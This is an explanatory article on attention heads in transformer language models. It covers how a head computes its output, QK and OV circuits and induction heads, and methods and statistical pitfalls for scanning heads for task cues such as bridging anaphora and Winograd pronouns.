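# Finding Task Information in Single Attention Heads, and What Attention Weights Can Explain

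## What an attention head computes and what it means to find information in one

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. An attention head moves information between these vectors by gathering it from other positions in the text and adding it to the vector at the current position. Language models contain hundreds or thousands of heads, and researchers often report that a single head, or a few, carries the information needed for a task, such as matching a pronoun with its noun or registering a negation. The cue is the word or relation in the input that the model must use to do the task.

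Attention heads are attractive to study for two reasons. First, every head produces attention weights, the shares between 0 and 1 that it gives to the source positions, and anyone can plot these over a text to see which words stand out. Second, heads run in parallel, so a researcher can disable one and leave the rest working (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether the plots explain what a model does. Much of that argument depends on the arithmetic inside a head and on how much people take a claim like "this head encodes the negation" to mean.

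### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system, and the core arithmetic of a head has hardly changed since. The transformer has a vector $x_i$ at each position $i$. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token. Every head and every feed-forward layer (which processes each position separately) then adds its output to $x_i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all the layers pass information to one another.

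A head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the residual stream into a query at the reading position $i$, and into a key and a value at each source position $j$:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The dot product of query and key scores how well a source position matches. The head divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

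$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because models that generate text from left to right mask out the later positions. The weights then mix the values, the fourth matrix maps the mixture back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to what was there:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = r_i W_O, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

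Modern models also rescale $x$ before each block reads it, a step called layer normalization, which the formulas here leave out.

Suppose a toy head is computing its output at "good" in the three tokens "not very good". Its query is $(2, 0, 1, 0)$, so $d_k = 4$ and the divisor is $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The values have only two numbers each to keep the sums short, since the formula doesn't require keys and values to have the same length.

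| Source token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| very | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| good | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) |

The weighted mixture of the values is $r = (2.00, 0.58)$. Suppose $W_O$ has the rows $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The head's output is then $(2.00, 0.58, 0, -2.00)$. If the residual stream at "good" held $(0, 0, 2, 1)$, it now holds $(2.00, 0.58, 2.00, -1.00)$. Suppose also that later layers use the fourth number as a measure of how favourable the text is. The head has changed that number from 1 to −1, and most of the change came from "not".

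Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the attention map less sharp. Without it, the toy head would give "not" a weight of 0.87. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the components of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and training stalls.

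Their original description also makes the heads look less separate than they are. The base model has eight heads per layer, each producing 64 numbers. It joins these into a list of 512 numbers and multiplies it by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, applying each block to its head's output and summing gives exactly the same result. Researchers can therefore speak of "the output of head 3". In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) also write the score of each possible next token as a sum, with one term per head, called the head's logit contribution, plus terms for the feed-forward layers and the original embedding.

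### Where a head reads and what it writes

The four matrices only ever act in pairs. Multiplying them out gives two:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

The score before the softmax is $x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} / \sqrt{d_k}$, and the output is $h_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$. $W_{QK}$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, determines what it writes. The formula for a head's attention weights doesn't include its own $W_{OV}$, so two heads can have identical attention maps but write different things. If the signs in the toy head's $W_O$ are reversed, the head still gives "not" two thirds of its attention, but it now raises the fourth number to 3 and makes the text look more favourable.

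Real models contain such pairs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, supplies the final name in a sentence. In their main example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its score. Two others attend to names in the same way but lower the score, so attention maps alone can't distinguish the two groups. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the OV circuit by itself. They fed it the vector of a name, as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in the output. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. For the other two heads, it was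 98% of the time after they flipped the sign of the OV matrix.

A head can also give a position a high weight and move almost nothing from it. The weights must sum to 1, so even a head with no good match in the text must give weight to some position. Elhage and colleagues found heads that default to one token, often the first in the text, whose value vector is very small. They recommend plotting each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, which gives a better idea of how much the head moves from each position. If the value vector of "not" in the toy example were $(0, 0)$, the attention map would look the same, but the fourth number would stay at 1.

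Even when a value vector has a large norm, the norm doesn't show which properties of the source the head has moved. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so the head passes on only a small part of what is at the source.

The split also limits the model. In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, what a head writes depends only on the source token, and the reading position affects only how strongly the head writes it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". That head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found many such errors in the weights of their small models.

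### Names, numbers and shared keys

Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, but their notations vary. Wang and colleagues write 9.9 or 10.0, and Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, writes L23H12. Both count from zero, so 10.0 is the first head of the eleventh layer. Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, count from one, so their 5:1 is the first head of the fifth layer, which Quirke would call L4H0. Anyone repeating a published result needs to check which numbering it uses before running anything.

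The number of heads in a model is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. The base version of BERT, the Google model that Pandit and Hou studied, has the same layout but reads text in both directions. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads.

In newer models, the heads are no longer fully separate. To generate text, a model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention to reduce this memory use. It divides a layer's query heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one key head and one value head. The number of groups can range from one, where the whole layer shares one set of keys and values, to the number of query heads, which gives the original design. According to *HydraHead* (2026), most modern large language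 models use grouped-query attention.

A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups thus has 32 attention maps but only 8 sets of keys and values. The four heads in a group can still attend to different positions because each has its own query. They can also produce different outputs because each has its own block of the output matrix, as the formulas in *TransMLA* (2025) show. Editing a query or an output affects only one head, but editing a key or a value affects the whole group, so the result of a key or value edit is not evidence about a single head.

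### Induction heads

The induction head is the standard example of a head with a known function. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two properties, which they measure on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying means that the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. They chose random tokens so that the ordinary statistics of language would not help predict the next token.

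An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Kettle" and the text has just reached "Mrs" again. For the induction head to attend to "Kettle", the key at "Kettle" must reflect the word before it, but the embedding of "Kettle" doesn't contain that information. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before, and it has already added the information that "Mrs" came before "Kettle" to the residual stream at "Kettle". At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches that key, and its OV circuit copies "Kettle". This mechanism therefore requires at least two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but none in their one-layer models.

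In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes the same circuit in terms of features, which are properties that a model represents as directions in its vectors. The previous-token head turns a feature X into "the previous token was X". The induction head's QK circuit matches a query X with the key "the previous token was X", and its OV circuit turns a feature Y at the matched position into "say Y".

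This example shows how attention maps can mislead. The induction head attends to "Kettle" because of "Mrs", but "Mrs" gets no special weight in its map. After the first layer, the vector at a position also holds information from other positions, so attending to a word's position is not the same as attending to the word. The previous-token head's map is even less helpful, since it shows only that the head always attends one step back, not what this is useful for.

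Researchers know less about how much induction heads matter in large models than about how they work. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They had strong causal evidence for small models without feed-forward layers, but mainly correlational evidence for large models.

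Later results support a role for induction heads but suggest that other components matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for the best head in each of eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01. Yet removing the feed-forward block in the same layer damaged in-context copying about as much as removing that head, or more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. In all three models tested, removing the function-vector heads hurt learning from a few examples more than removing the induction heads did. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the matching can also be looser than in the textbook account. A two-layer induction circuit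 can blend exact matches with matches on shorter stretches of context, and it approaches strict lookup only as its learned parameters grow large.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who writes that a head "encodes the cue" may mean any of the following.

1. The head attends to the cue: from the position where the model needs it, the head gives the cue's position a large attention weight.
2. The head's activation holds the cue in readable form: a simple classifier that sees only this activation can tell which cue the input contained.
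3. The answer depends on the head: if a researcher removes its output (an ablation), the model does worse on inputs where the cue matters.
4. The head's state carries the computation elsewhere: copied into a prompt with a different cue, it makes the model give the answer that the original cue calls for.

These claims need different tests because each concerns a different part of the mechanism. The QK circuit determines the attention weights, so the first claim doesn't establish what the head writes, or whether it writes anything of note. Pandit and Hou report that a few BERT heads consistently capture the link between, say, a basement and the house it belongs to. Their evidence about those heads supports the first kind of claim, because they measured the share of attention that runs between the two words.

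A classifier tests the second claim, but it can succeed on information that no later layer uses. Testing the third claim requires an intervention on the running model, and this claim can hold where the first fails. For example, the previous-token head pays no attention to "Kettle" from the second "Mrs", but the induction head still depends on the previous-token head. Testing the fourth requires two prompts, as well as control transfers, because moving any activation between prompts disturbs the model somewhat.

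Quirke calls the last three decodability, necessity and cross-prompt transfer, and adds a repair test that belongs with necessity. After removing a head, researchers put its own activation back into the same prompt and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Passing this test only shows that the activation has an effect in its original prompt, and none of the heads Quirke tested for transfer passed cleanly.

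## Scanning every head for attention to a cue

Most studies begin with the first of the four claims, that a head attends to the cue, because it is the easiest to check. Running the model once on a text gives the attention weights of every head, so a researcher can score all the heads without training anything or altering the model.

Researchers first annotate pairs of positions in a set of texts, marking where the model needs the cue and where the cue appears. They then define a score for the attention between the two positions, compute it for every head on every pair, and rank the heads by their average score. The ranking depends on several choices that papers often mention only briefly.

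### Bridging in BERT

Pandit and Hou applied this procedure to bridging, the link between a phrase and something earlier in the text that completes its meaning. In one of their examples, a sentence about Poland's shift from socialism later mentions "the economy", which readers take to mean Poland's economy. "The economy" is the anaphor and "Poland" is its antecedent. Bridging differs from coreference, in which both expressions refer to the same thing, as "she" and "Mary" might.

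The pairs came from ISNotes, a corpus of news articles in which annotators had marked 663 bridging anaphors. Pandit and Hou kept the 622 whose antecedent is a noun phrase and scored each of BERT-base's 144 heads on them. If the anaphor is at position $i$ and the antecedent at position $j$, the score of a head, which they call the bridging signal, is

$$s = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_m a_{im}}$$

where $m$ runs over the words of the input. They also computed the signal in reverse, from the antecedent to the anaphor.

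The scan used two kinds of input. In the first, BERT received only the sentences containing the anaphor and the antecedent, joined together even if they were far apart in the article. This kept the input short but made the text artificial. In the second, BERT also received everything in between, which kept the text natural, but BERT's limit on input length ruled out pairs more than ten sentences apart.

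Pandit and Hou plotted the results as heatmaps, with one cell per head. The results were similar for both inputs and both directions. The signal was strongest in the highest layers and weakest in the middle layers, except for the first head of layer 5. Six heads stood out fairly consistently: 5:1, 9:12, 11:3, 12:2, 12:3 and 12:4. Semantically close pairs such as "house" and "basement" tended to score higher. With the full text as input, the signal weakened as the distance between anaphor and antecedent grew, and it disappeared in the lower layers.

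The fall with distance is hard to interpret because the paper describes the denominator of the score in two ways. It first calls it the total attention paid to all the words in the input, as in the formula above, but later says that the sum is normalized by sentence length, which would make it an average. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the words, its signal under the first description is 0.05 in a 20-word input and 0.005 in a 200-word input. Under the second, its signal is 1 in both. The paper later uses cut-offs of 70% and 10%, which suggests the first description, since a share can't exceed 100%. In that case, at least part of the fall is probably arithmetic, because distant pairs come with longer inputs, where the same total attention is divided among more words. Some of the fall may still be real, since in a separate test of the whole model, BERT also got worse at choosing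 antecedents as they became more distant, except when they were in the article's first sentence.

In that separate test, Pandit and Hou inserted "of" and a blank after the anaphor ("the economy of ___") and chose the candidate that BERT rated most likely to fill it. This was right for 31.64% of 531 anaphors, with about 22 candidates each. Choosing the candidate with the most total attention from the six heads was right for 20.15%. A random choice among 22 would be right about 5% of the time, so the heads' attention tracks bridging to some degree. However, Pandit and Hou had picked the heads on the same corpus, and they never disabled or altered a head to test whether BERT's performance depends on it.

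### Choices that change the ranking

An anaphor or antecedent is often a phrase, but attention weights run between single tokens, so Pandit and Hou measured attention between the main words of the two phrases. Linguists call the main word of a phrase its head, which is unrelated to an attention head. The main word of "the political value of imposing sanctions against South Africa" is "value". For "the courts and the justice department", a purely grammatical rule would return "and", so they used "courts".

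BERT splits rarer words into several tokens, which happened to about 8% of the words studied in *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). The paper adds up the weights when a split word receives attention and averages them when it gives attention, so each word's outgoing attention still sums to 1. Averaging in both cases would understate the attention that split words receive. For example, a name in three pieces that receives 0.1 on each would count as 0.1 instead of 0.3.

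A scan also has to specify the direction of attention between two words. Clark and colleagues tested both directions for grammatical relations in BERT. In nearly every relation they list, the best head attended from the dependent word to the word that governs it, such as from an object to its verb. They suggest this is because each word has exactly one governor but may have many dependents. Left-to-right models mask out later positions, so a scan for bridging in one of them can measure attention only from "the economy" back to "Poland".

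The tokens that absorb attention cause more trouble. BERT's input includes a separator token at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that separators received more than half of all the attention in layers 6 to 10, when an even spread would have given them about 1/64. They thought it more likely that a head attends to the separator as a "no-op", to do nothing when its own function doesn't apply, than that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. At the separator positions, the heads gave more than 90% of their attention to separators, so they gathered very little from the passage. In head 8-10, for instance, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also estimated that, from layer 5 on, changes in the attention to separators would make very little difference to BERT's outputs.

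In current models, the absorbing token is usually the first one, the default that Elhage and colleagues noticed. Researchers call it an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts its share at 20–50% of all attention in some cases. The amount varies between heads. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Researchers still disagree about what sinks do. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats them as a no-op and a more recent analysis in which the sink holds global information about the input that affects the output. Sinks also persist in newer architectures. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that adding a gate to the attention layers halved the model's largest internal values, but changed the share of attention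 on the first token by no more than it normally varies between training runs.

Pandit and Hou left special tokens out of both parts of their ratio. This is reasonable, but it can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose head A gives 98% of its attention to the sink, 1.5% to the antecedent and 0.5% to everything else. Head B gives 20% to the sink, 40% to the antecedent and 40% to everything else. Without the sink, A scores 0.75 and B only 0.50, although B gives the antecedent about 27 times as much attention. A's score might still mean something, since A attends more to the antecedent than to the other words, but A is probably moving very little information from it. It is safer to report the raw weight next to the ratio.

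Finally, a head can score well because of where the cue usually stands. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next. Such a head will score well on any relation that usually holds between neighbouring words. They therefore compared each head with a baseline that always chooses the word a fixed number of positions away, using the best offset for each relation. They counted a head as right when the word it attended to most was the correct one.

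| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Particle to its verb ("gave up") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun modifier to its noun ("stock market") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

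The particle head has the highest accuracy in the table, but a rule that ignores the words scores within eight points of it. For noun modifiers, the best head is barely more accurate than the rule. The direct-object head is much better evidence of sensitivity to grammar, even though its accuracy is lower.

Coreference requires stronger baselines. Clark and colleagues checked how often a head attended most to a correct antecedent of a mention. Head 5-4 did so 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest other mention and 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word. A small rule-based system that also checked number, gender and person reached 69%, so one head with no training on the task came close to a set of handwritten rules. Pandit and Hou give no comparable baseline for bridging, so it is difficult to say how much of their six heads' 20.15% comes from attending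 to nearby nouns.

### Using attention to answer questions

If a head's attention picks out the right antecedent, researchers can also use it to answer test questions. Around 2019, several researchers tried this on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small," for example, the task is to decide what "it" refers to. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets only one of the two versions right.

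Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, answered such questions from BERT's attention weights alone. Their maximum attention score uses every head. For each one, they compared the attention between the pronoun and each candidate, kept the larger weight and set the other to zero. A candidate's score is its share of what remains:

$$\text{MAS}(c) = \frac{\sum_{l,h} A_c(l,h)\, M_c(l,h)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_{l,h} A_{c'}(l,h)\, M_{c'}(l,h)}$$

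Here $A_c(l,h)$ is the attention between the pronoun and candidate $c$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $M_c(l,h)$ is 1 if $c$ has the largest weight in that head and 0 otherwise. A toy model with three heads shows the effect of the mask:

| Head | "trophy" | "suitcase" | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 for "trophy" |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 for "suitcase" |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 for "suitcase" |

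Without the mask, the candidates tie at 0.45. With it, "suitcase" gets 0.35 of the remaining 0.65, or 54%, and wins.

This method correctly answered 68.3% of PDP-60, a set of 60 pronoun problems, and 60.3% of the harder WSC-273, a set of 273 Winograd problems. Klein and Nabi reported both as improvements on the best earlier results, which were 66.7% and 57.1%. The gain is one question on PDP-60 and about nine on WSC-273. Klein and Nabi also mention an earlier language model that scored 62.6% on WSC-273 after training on text selected to suit the questions.

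A later test gave this result only weak support. Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, collected 3,961 Winograd problems in six languages and tested the same score on two multilingual models. Its accuracy averaged 51.6% with multilingual BERT and 56.2% with the larger XLM-R, where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that adding up all the heads is a weak method, although the models and most of the problems were different from Klein and Nabi's.

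Tikhonov and Ryabinin instead used training to determine how much weight to give each head. For each problem, they measured the attention between the pronoun and each candidate in every head, then subtracted the second candidate's values from the first's. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the right answer from these differences. To look for heads that matter in every language, they ranked XLM-R's 384 heads by the size of their weights in the classifiers and kept the five that ranked highest on average across the six languages. The table gives the average accuracy with different sets of heads when the classifier was trained on English problems and tested on problems in the other five languages.

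| Heads used | Trained classifier (%) | Maximum attention score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 384 | 66.7 | 56.2 |
| Five random heads | 63.9 | 56.6 |
| Five top-ranked heads | 66.3 | 65.6 |

Tikhonov and Ryabinin conclude that a small, language-independent set of heads holds most of the useful information. The last column supports this, because Klein and Nabi's score improves by more than nine points when it uses only those five heads. The classifier results are less convincing, because five heads chosen at random come within 2.4 points of the top five, so much of the useful information must be spread across the model. The 65.6% may also be too high, because Tikhonov and Ryabinin used labelled problems in all six languages to find the five heads and then tested the score on the same collections.

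In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT relies on common sense or on superficial patterns when it answers multiple-choice questions. Each question in their dataset contains a concept, such as "bird", that a knowledge base links to the right answer, such as "cage". They counted a head as correct on a question if, in that head, the answer attended more to the linked concept than to any other word in the question. The best head was correct on 46.8% of 1,147 questions and the average head on 12.4%, while random attention would be correct on 10.5%. The average head was barely better than chance, so the evidence for commonsense links comes from a minority of heads.

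Cui and colleagues also compared attention with the model's answers, which the other scans did not do. After training BERT on the task, they counted how many of the twelve heads in its top layer linked the question concept most strongly to the right answer out of the five options. When none did, BERT answered 21% of the questions correctly, and when all twelve did, it answered every one correctly. Easy questions could produce this correlation by making both the attention and the answer right. They therefore also removed heads, and accuracy fell faster when they removed the heads with the strongest links first.

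The Winograd problems are now mostly of historical interest as a test of language models. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy on WSC-273 rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November, after researchers began training large models further on similar problems. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, concluded that solving the problems does not demonstrate common sense. On WinoGrande, a larger and harder successor, GPT-4 (2023) scored 87.5% and people scored 94%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

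Many researchers who study how models handle pronouns now start by intervening on the model and look at attention weights later, if at all. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) first showed that the attention heads in layer 23 directly affect which pronoun the model produces. It then used attention weights to describe two of those heads, L23H12 and L23H13, which attend to the people the pronoun could refer to. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) selected heads by activation patching, then removed them to measure the effect on accuracy.

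### The best of many heads

The best of 144 heads will score higher than a typical head even if none of them does anything relevant, and the size of this gap depends on the number of examples. Cui and colleagues compared both the average head and the best head with the same 10.5% baseline. If 144 heads each attended to question words at random and independently, the best would score about 13% on 1,147 questions. The actual best head scored 46.8%, far above that.

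But Cui and colleagues also named a best head for each type of relation, and two of the types had only nine questions. With nine questions, the best of 144 random guessers would typically get four right, or 44%. The best heads for these two types scored 62% and 69%, which is six times the baseline but only about one and a half times what selection alone would produce. Real heads aren't independent, so these figures are rough. Still, showing that a head specializes in one relation takes far more than nine examples.

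Significance tests have the same problem. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven of 144 useless heads would appear significant, as would about 51 of 1,024. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this on a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Without correction for the number of comparisons, many of its internal activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that used a similar analysis and found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

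One remedy is to compare the best head's score with the best score under shuffled labels. In a bridging scan, a researcher could replace every true antecedent with another noun from the same text, recompute all 144 scores, and record the highest. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance. A p-value below 5% requires at least twenty repetitions, because the smallest p-value that $B$ repetitions can give is $1/(B+1)$.

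A second comparison uses random weights. Clark and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicts each word's governor from word vectors and the attention of all the heads. The classifier was right for 77% of words with BERT's real attention and for 30% with attention from a network whose weights were random apart from its embeddings. A rule that always chooses the next word to the right got 26%, so nearly all of the classifier's advantage over that rule depended on what BERT had learned.

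The simplest protection is to choose heads on one part of the data and report their scores on another. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) says that, as a general rule, researchers testing claims about a model's internals should fix the targets, data splits and interventions before they measure anything on held-out cases. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) did this kind of split in *Counting on Thinking*, their study of how models count letters that arrive one at a time. They used some blocks of conversation to choose the heads that attend to the letters, and separate blocks for the analysis.

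Splitting the data also shows how stable a ranking is. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few sentences of a model's written reasoning. It scored every head on half of its mathematics problems and again on the other half, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.67. Some heads therefore do this consistently, but the exact order varies with the problems, of which there were only ten. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranked 144 heads by the damage done when each was removed, and the rankings on the two parts of its data correlated at 0.974.

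The split should be by document or problem, because pairs from the same article share names and topics and so are not independent. Held-out data cannot expose a positional shortcut, because a head that always attends to the previous word does so in both halves, and its score will replicate. To rule out such a shortcut, the scan needs a fixed-offset baseline or, for longer links, wrong candidates that are as close to the anaphor as the right one.

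## Separating the cases a head handles from those it misses

Heads with the same average score can behave very differently. A head that gives the antecedent 30% of its attention on average might do so on every pair, or give 90% on a third of the pairs and almost nothing on the rest. In error analysis, researchers sort the cases by how well the head does on them, then look for a property that separates the groups. The head may respond to that property or to another one that varies with it.

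### Easy and difficult bridging pairs

For the six BERT heads that stood out in their scan, Pandit and Hou called an anaphor-antecedent pair easy if its bridging signal (the antecedent's share of the anaphor's attention) was above 70%, and difficult if it was below 10%. They read through pairs from both groups and published three examples from each. The easy ones include "the disease" with "infection" and a woman's "house" with "the basement". The difficult ones include "a consultant" with the company Delmed, and an oil production-sharing "pool" with OPEC. Pandit and Hou concluded that semantically close pairs are easy for these heads, while distant pairs and pairs that require context or common sense are difficult.

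This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The split uses the heads' own scores, so it is true by definition that the heads attend more to the antecedent in easy pairs. A difference in semantic closeness would be a real finding, but Pandit and Hou judged closeness by reading the pairs rather than measuring it. They also don't report how many pairs fell into each group, or how they combined the scores of six heads into one.

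Distance could explain the same examples. All three easy pairs lie within a single sentence, and all three difficult pairs cross a sentence boundary. Distant pairs also require longer inputs, which probably weaken the signal on their own. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to test easy pairs that are far apart and difficult pairs that are close together, such as a "house" and its "basement" three sentences apart, or Delmed and its consultant in the same clause.

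### What the whole model does with the same pairs

Pandit and Hou's other test, in which the model fills the blank in "the economy of ___", doesn't use the heads' scores. RoBERTa-large, a larger, retrained relative of BERT-base, gave their best result, choosing the right antecedent for 28.05% of all 663 anaphors. The best trained system at the time reached 50.08%, and a 2013 system with hand-designed features reached 36.35%. RoBERTa had no training on bridging, so it had evidently learned some of the relation from ordinary text.

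They also varied how much text BERT-base received. The table gives its accuracy when it chose among all earlier mentions in the article, about 148 per anaphor.

| Text in the input | With "of" (%) | Without "of" (%) | With "of", context shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor phrase only | 17.20 | 5.62 | – |
| Anaphor's sentence | 22.82 | 7.71 | 10.28 |
| Anaphor's and antecedent's sentences | 27.81 | 9.61 | 10.93 |
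| Anaphor's sentence, the two before it and the article's first | 26.36 | 12.21 | 11.41 |

BERT was right for 17.20% of the anaphors without seeing any of the surrounding text (the top left figure), while a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. It can only have done this from associations between words, which gives some support to the idea that semantic closeness matters. Adding context raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Shuffling the context brought accuracy below the result with no context, so the extra words helped only when they formed sentences.

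Accuracy ranged from 38.65% in the best distance group to 10.98% for antecedents more than two sentences back. But the 91 antecedents in that last group were missing from the text that BERT received, so the low score reflects missing text as well as distance.

BERT also failed on the consultant and pool pairs, which the six heads missed. Pandit and Hou attribute these errors to a lack of sophisticated knowledge, which is plausible, although both pairs also cross a sentence boundary. Other errors came from the test itself. When the anaphor is "one man" and the antecedent is "employees", the right answer produces the phrase "one man of employees", which BERT rates as unlikely because it is bad English. Researchers need to remove such errors from the sample before interpreting the rest.

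### Sorting cases without looking at the head

Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, defined difficulty without using the model they wanted to study. They used COPA, a causal reasoning test in which each item has a premise and two alternatives. Given the premise that a man broke his toe, for example, the model must decide whether the more likely cause is a hole in his sock or a hammer dropped on his foot.

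Kavumba and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the alternatives alone. Without the premise it should have scored 50%, but it averaged 59.6%, because some words appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. The word "a", for example, appeared in only one of the two alternatives in 21.2% of the training items, and that alternative was right 57.5% of the time. They called a test item easy if the model solved it without the premise in all three training runs, which gave 190 easy items and 310 hard ones. Some of the easy items must be luck, since guessing would get about 62 of the 500 right in all three runs.

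| Model | Training set | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original COPA | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA, 500 items | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA, 1,000 items | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original COPA | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA, 1,000 items | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT's 12-point gap suggests that it relied partly on word patterns in the answers. Kavumba and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training data. For every original item, they wrote a second premise that made the other answer correct, so that no word appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. After training on this balanced set, BERT's gap almost disappeared. With the same number of training items as before, the gap fell to four points.

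The split is less independent for RoBERTa, because a RoBERTa model produced it. RoBERTa probably used the word patterns too, though less than BERT did. Its gap of 6.3 points was statistically significant and also disappeared after balanced training. Kavumba and colleagues, however, conclude that RoBERTa doesn't appear to exploit the patterns.

The same approach works for heads. *HeadMem* (2026) examines heads that find relevant passages in long documents. Compared with 0.38% for other heads in a Llama model, these heads put 8.99% of a question word's attention just after occurrences of the same word in the document. These heads miss evidence that shares no word with the question. A researcher can label every case for shared words before measuring any head, so this explanation of the failures could have turned out false. For bridging, a separate model could rate how closely the two nouns are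 associated.

### Sorting cases by the model's answer

A third way to divide the cases is by whether the model got the answer right. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model can do a task with one prompt wording and fail with another. It focuses on heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task, such as "opposite" when the prompt asks for an antonym. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and the heads' outputs were larger.

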